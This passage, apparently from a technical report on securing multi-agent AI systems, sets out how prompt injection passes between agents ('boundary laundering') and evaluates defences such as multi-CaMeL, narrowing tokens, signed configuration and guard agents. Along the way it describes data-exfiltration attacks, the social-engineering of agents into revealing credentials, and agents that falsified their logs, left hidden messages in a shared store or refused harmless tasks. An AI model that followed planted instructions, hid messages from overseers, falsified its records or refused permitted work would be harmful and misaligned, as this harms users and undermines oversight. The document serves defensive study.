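In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. An orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent, and the notification agent could send email and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

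1. The database agent's planner writes a program that fetches the records. The planted text arrives as the value of a variable, so the planner doesn't see it.
2. The orchestrator receives the records as a variable too. Its quarantined model summarises them, and the planted instruction survives in the summary.
3. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into a sentence that asks the notification agent to send it to Julie.
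4. The notification agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner therefore reads the planted instruction and writes a program with two steps, the message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

The guarantee fails between steps 3 and 4. The orchestrator's interpreter records that the summary came from the database, but the message to the next agent is plain text and carries no tags. The attack does not change the first two agents' programs, and the third agent also follows CaMeL's rules, since its program depends only on what its user asked. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The same rise in authority occurs when the example company's Planner copies a stranger's sentence into the Deployer's instructions.

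Running CaMeL in each agent still stops attacks that depend on taking over the agent that reads the hostile text. Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt Naik and colleagues' database attack, in which the planted text has to make the database agent fetch a private table. The attack failed in all five trials. That is a small sample, since an attack that works a third of the time would fail five times in a row about 13 per cent of the time.

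They also prove that the weakness is general. They say that a system has control-flow integrity if trusted information alone fixes the plan of possible actions. Untrusted data may select a branch that the plan already contains, but may not add one. Their claim covers any tree of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data. If the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's result to another, some user request will break the integrity of the whole system, even though every agent has it individually. There are two cases to prove:

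- If the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, a request can make it read the data and then put the data into its instruction to the child.
- If it has only a parent, a request can make the parent call it twice and put the first answer into the second instruction.

The proof shows that a dangerous request exists, without showing that ordinary requests are dangerous. But most of an orchestrator's work takes the form "read this and tell the other agent about it".

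### Separate channels for orders and data

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every call from parent to child two parts. The message contains the order, which the child's planner reads. The variables contain the data, which the child's program can use but its planner can't see. The interpreter enforces one rule for the message m:

sources(m) ∩ {tool outputs} = ∅.

The Planner could therefore tell the Mailer to send the attached comparison to the attached recipients, but any sentence from a supplier's page would have to be in the attachment. The variables keep their tags when they are passed on, so a policy can still check the tags when the Mailer sends the email.

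Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, with 949 attacks per model and set-up. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 per cent comes to about nine of the 4,745 attacks, five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of them cases of boundary laundering. The benchmark's attacks come from a test for single agents, so they probably understate what an attacker targeting the boundary could do. The experiments also used no data policies, so they don't show how well CaMeL keeps a private value from reaching the wrong person.

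The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks that each system completed, on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
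| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

Peters-Gill and colleagues are generous in calling the performance loss modest for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points on MultiAgentDojo, almost a quarter of its previous score, and Fable 5 lost about as much on AssetOpsBench. Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps after recognising a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent.

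None of the benchmark's attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so an operator who added CaMeL would have accepted its drawbacks for no measured gain. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and entrants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model tested.

Most of the lost tasks needed a step that nobody could foresee before reading the data. An ordinary orchestrator changes its plan when a child reports a problem, and Triedman and colleagues' false error reports exploited this behaviour. CaMeL removes both the behaviour and the weakness. In some runs, a child couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the parent's program, already written, continued unchanged.

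Agents can complete a task without producing a useful result. In one published example, the user asked for feedback to be sent to two people about their websites. Under multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator's planner wrote the feedback in advance and praised the "clean design" of a site whose content it never saw. Peters-Gill and colleagues count this as a success because the agents sent the messages and ignored the injection.

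Multi-CaMeL covers a tree of existing agents that communicate only by calls and answers. It doesn't cover shared stores, such as the one OpenAI's agents turned into a message board, or agents that message one another as equals. In a factory, the parent also writes the child's standing instructions, so the rule for messages would have to apply to those and to every instruction file. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises CaMeL's interpreter because it can label a value as trusted even when the value depends on an untrusted condition. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so the present software may not always enforce its own rule.

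### Credentials that can only narrow

CaMeL restricts how text can change a plan. Credentials can limit the damage if the plan goes wrong anyway. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, uses the term "scope attenuation" for permissions that verifiably shrink at each step from one agent to the next.

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, specifies a token that works this way. A token here is a signed digital permit that lists tools and the values an agent may use with them. If C(x) is the set of tool calls that x's token allows, every step must satisfy

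C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

The example company's Planner could derive a token for the Researcher as follows. The lifetime and depth figures come from Niyikiza's example.

| | Planner's token | Researcher's token |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The company's token server | The Planner |
| Tools | Read pages, send email, publish | Read pages |
| Pages | Price lists of suppliers A and B | Price list of supplier A |
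| Lifetime | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Position in the chain | 0, with a maximum of 3 | 1, with a maximum of 3 |
| Link to the parent's token | None | A fingerprint of the Planner's token |

To read supplier A's list, the Researcher presents both tokens and signs the request with its own key. A checkpoint in front of the tool verifies the signatures, confirms that the second token allows nothing beyond the first, and compares the requested page with the list. It doesn't need to contact the token server.

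If the page tells the Researcher to publish something on the web server, the checkpoint refuses because the Researcher's token doesn't include publishing. If the Researcher derives a new token that does include it, the checkpoint rejects the whole chain, because a derived token can't include anything that the Researcher's own token lacks.

But the attacker can still go through the Planner. If the Researcher's report leads the Planner to publish a false price, the Planner can give the Deployer a valid token for the job. Niyikiza acknowledges that a misled agent in the middle of the chain can choose limits that suit an attacker without breaking any rule. The Planner must also hold every power it hands out, a drawback the scheme shares with Cai and colleagues' capability registry.

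Tokens that work without the server are hard to revoke. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the specification and recommends short lifetimes. On the mailing list where he announced the draft, a reviewer, Neil, asked what prevents an agent at the end of the chain from sending a broader parent token back to an agent higher up. The question is fair because the required signature covers only the last token in the chain. *AgentCap* (2026) checks every step of the chain for revocation each time, so the checkpoint needs current information. It also requires an explicit rule for which types of agent may delegate to which. Such a rule could have prevented Google's sorting agent from starting a more powerful one.

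*Bounded Agents* adds prohibited combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external message. Its scope has four parts: resources R, action types A, classes of data D, and forbidden combinations X. When a parent with scope 1 delegates to a role with scope 2, the child receives

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Permissions can be narrowed and prohibitions added, but neither change can be reversed. Software outside the model keeps a history of the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

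Xabier Muruaga's evaluation is unusually demanding in one respect, because it inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one, as if the attack had already succeeded. Data theft on AgentDojo fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero. A further check, which compares each action with the declared task, cut manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. Task completion fell by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. The guarantee holds only for combinations that somebody has listed, and the threat model excludes attacks that span sessions, such as Dai and colleagues' backdoor. For the example company, the obvious rule would forbid publishing after reading a stranger's page, which is what the company exists to do.

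### What the standards bodies have settled

No standard for narrowing credentials was in force by autumn 2026. Most products use OAuth, a system for giving one program limited access to another. According to *AIP* (2026), MCP has adopted OAuth 2.1, and the agent messaging protocol A2A supports token exchange, in which an agent asks a server for a new token to pass on.

Sources disagree about how much protection token exchange gives. Niyikiza writes that the server enforces the reduction in scope. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states that an agent can request, and receive, a broader scope than an intermediary in the chain held. Both can be right, because the result depends on how the operator has set up the server. *AIP* states that the new token keeps no record of the chain, but Niyikiza and Muruaga note that it can list the earlier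 agents. This list doesn't limit what the last agent may do.

Okta, which sells identity software, reports that no major identity provider natively supports Macaroons or Biscuits, two older kinds of token whose permissions holders can narrow themselves. Okta's own method for managing access between applications became part of MCP in November 2025. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review, found no production-ready standard that lets every server along a chain trace an agent's authority back to a person.

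Several proposals are before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and Niyikiza's has no formal standing. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifiable record of the delegation chain. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft from September, is meant to converge with Niyikiza's. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the furthest along. An IETF working group has adopted it and is continuing it under a new name. It explains how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol.

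In the United States, NIST (2026) published a concept paper on agent identity in February and asked for comments. It received over 600 responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also says a demonstration project is planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments, according to NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The proposals resemble one another, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against treating agreement among a few early papers as a settled consensus.

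### Which controls slowed NVIDIA's attackers

NVIDIA's attack team spent six months testing agents, most of them connected to chat services, and reported in July 2026 which defences had worked. System prompts that forbid risky behaviour and second models that judge commands both failed. The team often only had to claim that it was debugging or had administrator rights. The second models also tended to approve routine work such as running tests and installing packages, which can run an attacker's code.

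Agents that answered only authorised users were much harder to attack. Strict limits on outgoing network connections forced the team to work through the conversation, which was slower and less reliable. The limits did not protect credentials the agents could see, because the team persuaded agents to reveal them in the chat. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping credentials where neither the model nor its command line can read them.

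These findings are worth taking seriously because skilled attackers tried repeatedly to get past the controls, but they are weaker as measurements. NVIDIA does not report the number of agents or attempts, and its own sandbox is among those it recommends.

### Controls on configuration

An agent that can write settings files may be able to run programs through them, so NVIDIA advises operators to have the operating system block writes outside a workspace that contains nothing executable. This closes the route from Copilot to Claude Code. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm in a similar way, by discarding the agent's edits. In the example company, the Researcher would get a folder for notes, and the four agents' settings would belong to an account that none of them can use.

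An operator can require a signature for configurations that have to change while the system runs. A person or a separate service reviews the new file and signs its fingerprint with a key that no agent holds, and the framework refuses to load a file whose signature doesn't match. At the next start, it would reject an AGENTS.md that had been changed without approval. *Bounded Agents* includes signed configuration in its design, but assumes that attackers can't forge signatures or reach the signing system, so its experiments don't test this part. A signature also shows only who approved a file. AWS itself distributed the tampered Amazon Q extension, so a signature added at release would have been valid despite the tampering.

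Somebody must therefore look at the change before signing it. Niyikiza lists what an approval system would have to define, including exactly what data the person signs, how long the approval lasts and whose approval counts. Okta recommends asking for approval through a channel that the agent can't reach, such as a notification on a phone. Both would help against attacks such as Fishbein's on Kiro, where the developer had approved only a download.

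The burden of approvals depends on how often the system asks for them. There seem to be no reliable measurements of this burden, only complaints such as one from an OpenClaw owner who spent up to half an hour a day on approvals. Suppose a person approves 50 requests a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile. She would see a hostile request about once every 200 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones, and would be unlikely to still be reading carefully.

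A person also cannot approve every new child agent in a large factory, since a full OpenClaw tree can contain thousands. The company could instead approve four roles, each with fixed instructions, fixed tools and a maximum scope. The framework would create children from these roles automatically, refuse anything that departs from them, and require a person's approval only for changes to a role and for actions that nobody can undo. In most weeks the owner would see one request, to publish the comparison. She would then have a reason to look at the page, although she could still miss a small change to one price.

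A record of who configured each agent makes it possible to check the other controls. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) notes that existing logs often capture isolated events and don't consistently show how one agent's authority came from another. For a factory, each entry would need at least the time, the agent or person who made the change, the sources they had read, the agent affected, and fingerprints of the old and new configurations. The framework should write the record, since some of OpenAI's agents experimented with falsifying theirs. The design in *Bounded Agents* goes further and refuses any action that it can't record.

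### Whether one agent can guard others

A guard agent can notice things that fixed rules miss, such as a price list that suddenly reads like instructions. It also works at any hour and doesn't tire of reviewing approval requests. But it has to read the same hostile text as the agents it protects. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) showed that the material a defensive agent inspects can hijack it. A guard that runs on the same model as the other agents may also miss the same attacks.

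What matters most is which powers the guard has. Suppose an action goes ahead only if the fixed rules allow it and the guard doesn't object:

allowed = rules permit ∧ guard does not object.

An attacker who hijacks this guard can silence it, which leaves the rules' protection in place, or make it object to everything, which stops the work. Neither gives the attacker new powers. The danger is much greater if the guard can override a rule, approve a configuration, or run commands to examine a suspicious file. MaMa's designs, in which agents approve one another's risky actions, have this weakness once an attacker controls most of the agents. A guard is therefore useful as an extra source of objections and alarms, provided that it runs without credentials and a person or ordinary software decides how to respond.

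### Recovering a fleet

Suppose an owner learns at 9:30 that the Researcher has read a hostile page, and the record shows these events:

- 9:00: the Planner creates the Researcher.
- 9:02: the Planner creates a Translator.
- 9:05: the Researcher reads the page.
- 9:10: the Researcher reports to the Planner.
- 9:12 and 9:15: the Planner creates the Mailer and the Deployer.

No published exercise seems to have tested how to recover an agent factory, so the order of recovery steps below is based on reasoning and on the incidents of 2026.

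The owner switches off agent creation in the framework and locks all shared configuration. Asking the Planner to stop isn't enough, because a hijacked Planner could replace each agent as fast as the owner removed it.

**Revoking credentials.** An attacker can still use stolen credentials after every agent has stopped, so the owner should change any password that a suspect agent could read, and revoke the Planner's token and all tokens derived from it. Sweeney's July 2026 IETF draft proposes such cascading revocation, along with records that reveal tampering. If the checkpoint verifies tokens offline, the owner may have to wait for them to expire, which can take up to half an hour for the Researcher's token.

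**Trace the descendants, and everyone else the attack could have reached.** The Researcher has no children, so a search of its descendants finds nothing. The attack went upwards, through its report. If t(a) is the earliest time at which agent a could have been compromised, then b is also a suspect if, at or after t(a), a suspect agent a

- created b or changed its configuration,
- sent b a message, or
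- wrote to a store that b then read.

The owner repeats the test until it finds no new suspects. The report makes the Planner a suspect from 9:10, which in turn makes the Mailer and the Deployer suspects. The Translator started earlier and is clean if nothing reached it after 9:10. If the company has no such record, it has to treat all five agents as compromised. The owner stops the suspects, children before parents, but keeps copies of their memories and logs for the investigation. If the fault is in a template, the trace has to include every system that the software firm built from that version.

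The owner rebuilds from a clean configuration by restoring signed files from before 9:05, issuing new credentials, and starting with empty memories and shared stores. Even a summary written by the old Planner could carry the instruction into the new one. If any suspect agent could run programs, the machine needs rebuilding too, since Cai and colleagues' test program survived the agent that installed it. The owner should observe one new set of agents running before agent creation resumes.

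A clean start also has to close the path the attack used. OpenAI emptied its package store but left that path open, because agents could still write to the store. If OpenAI is right that training had taught the model to leave messages there, the rebuild would have needed both a different model and a store that agents could only read.

### The defences compared

The ratings of the evidence in this table are judgements, based on who tested a defence and how hard they tried to defeat it.

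| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent | Text that adds actions to the plan of the agent handling it | Text that becomes an order to the next agent, and false data | Fairly strong for fixed attacks on five models; untested here against attackers who adapt |
| Multi-CaMeL | Also text that a parent would pass on as an order | False data, shared stores, agents that message one another as equals | Moderate: no successes in 4,745 attacks, but the gain over CaMeL rests on about nine |
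| Narrowing credentials | A child that exceeds its parent's authority | A misled parent, misuse within the token's scope, stolen keys until they expire | Sound design, little testing against attacks |
| Forbidden combinations of actions | Data theft in several permitted steps | Combinations nobody listed, attacks across sessions | Moderate: demanding tests by the design's own author |
| Configuration that agents cannot write | Agents that change their own or another's settings | Hostile messages, and hostile files that the operator installs | Strong: follows from the operating system's limits, and fits the AgentWorm trials |
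| Signed configuration | Changes that nobody approved | Harmful changes that somebody approved | Weak: no test found |
| Approval by a person | Visible, unusual actions | Hidden effects and tired reviewers | Mixed: researchers have bypassed several versions |
| Network limits and protected credentials | Direct data theft, and reuse of credentials elsewhere | Data that leaves through permitted channels | Moderate: NVIDIA's experience, without figures |
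| Record of who configured whom | Nothing directly, but it makes tracing possible | All harm before somebody reads it | Weak: proposals only |
| Guard agent | Some attacks that no rule describes | Text that hijacks or deceives the guard | Weak as a main defence |
| MaMa's team designs | Harm from a minority of hijacked agents | A hijacked designer, or a flaw in a shared model | Moderate: one research group, with a mid-sized attacking model |
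| Fleet recovery | Further harm after discovery | Earlier harm, and behaviour trained into the model | Weak: no published exercise, and one failed clean-up at OpenAI |
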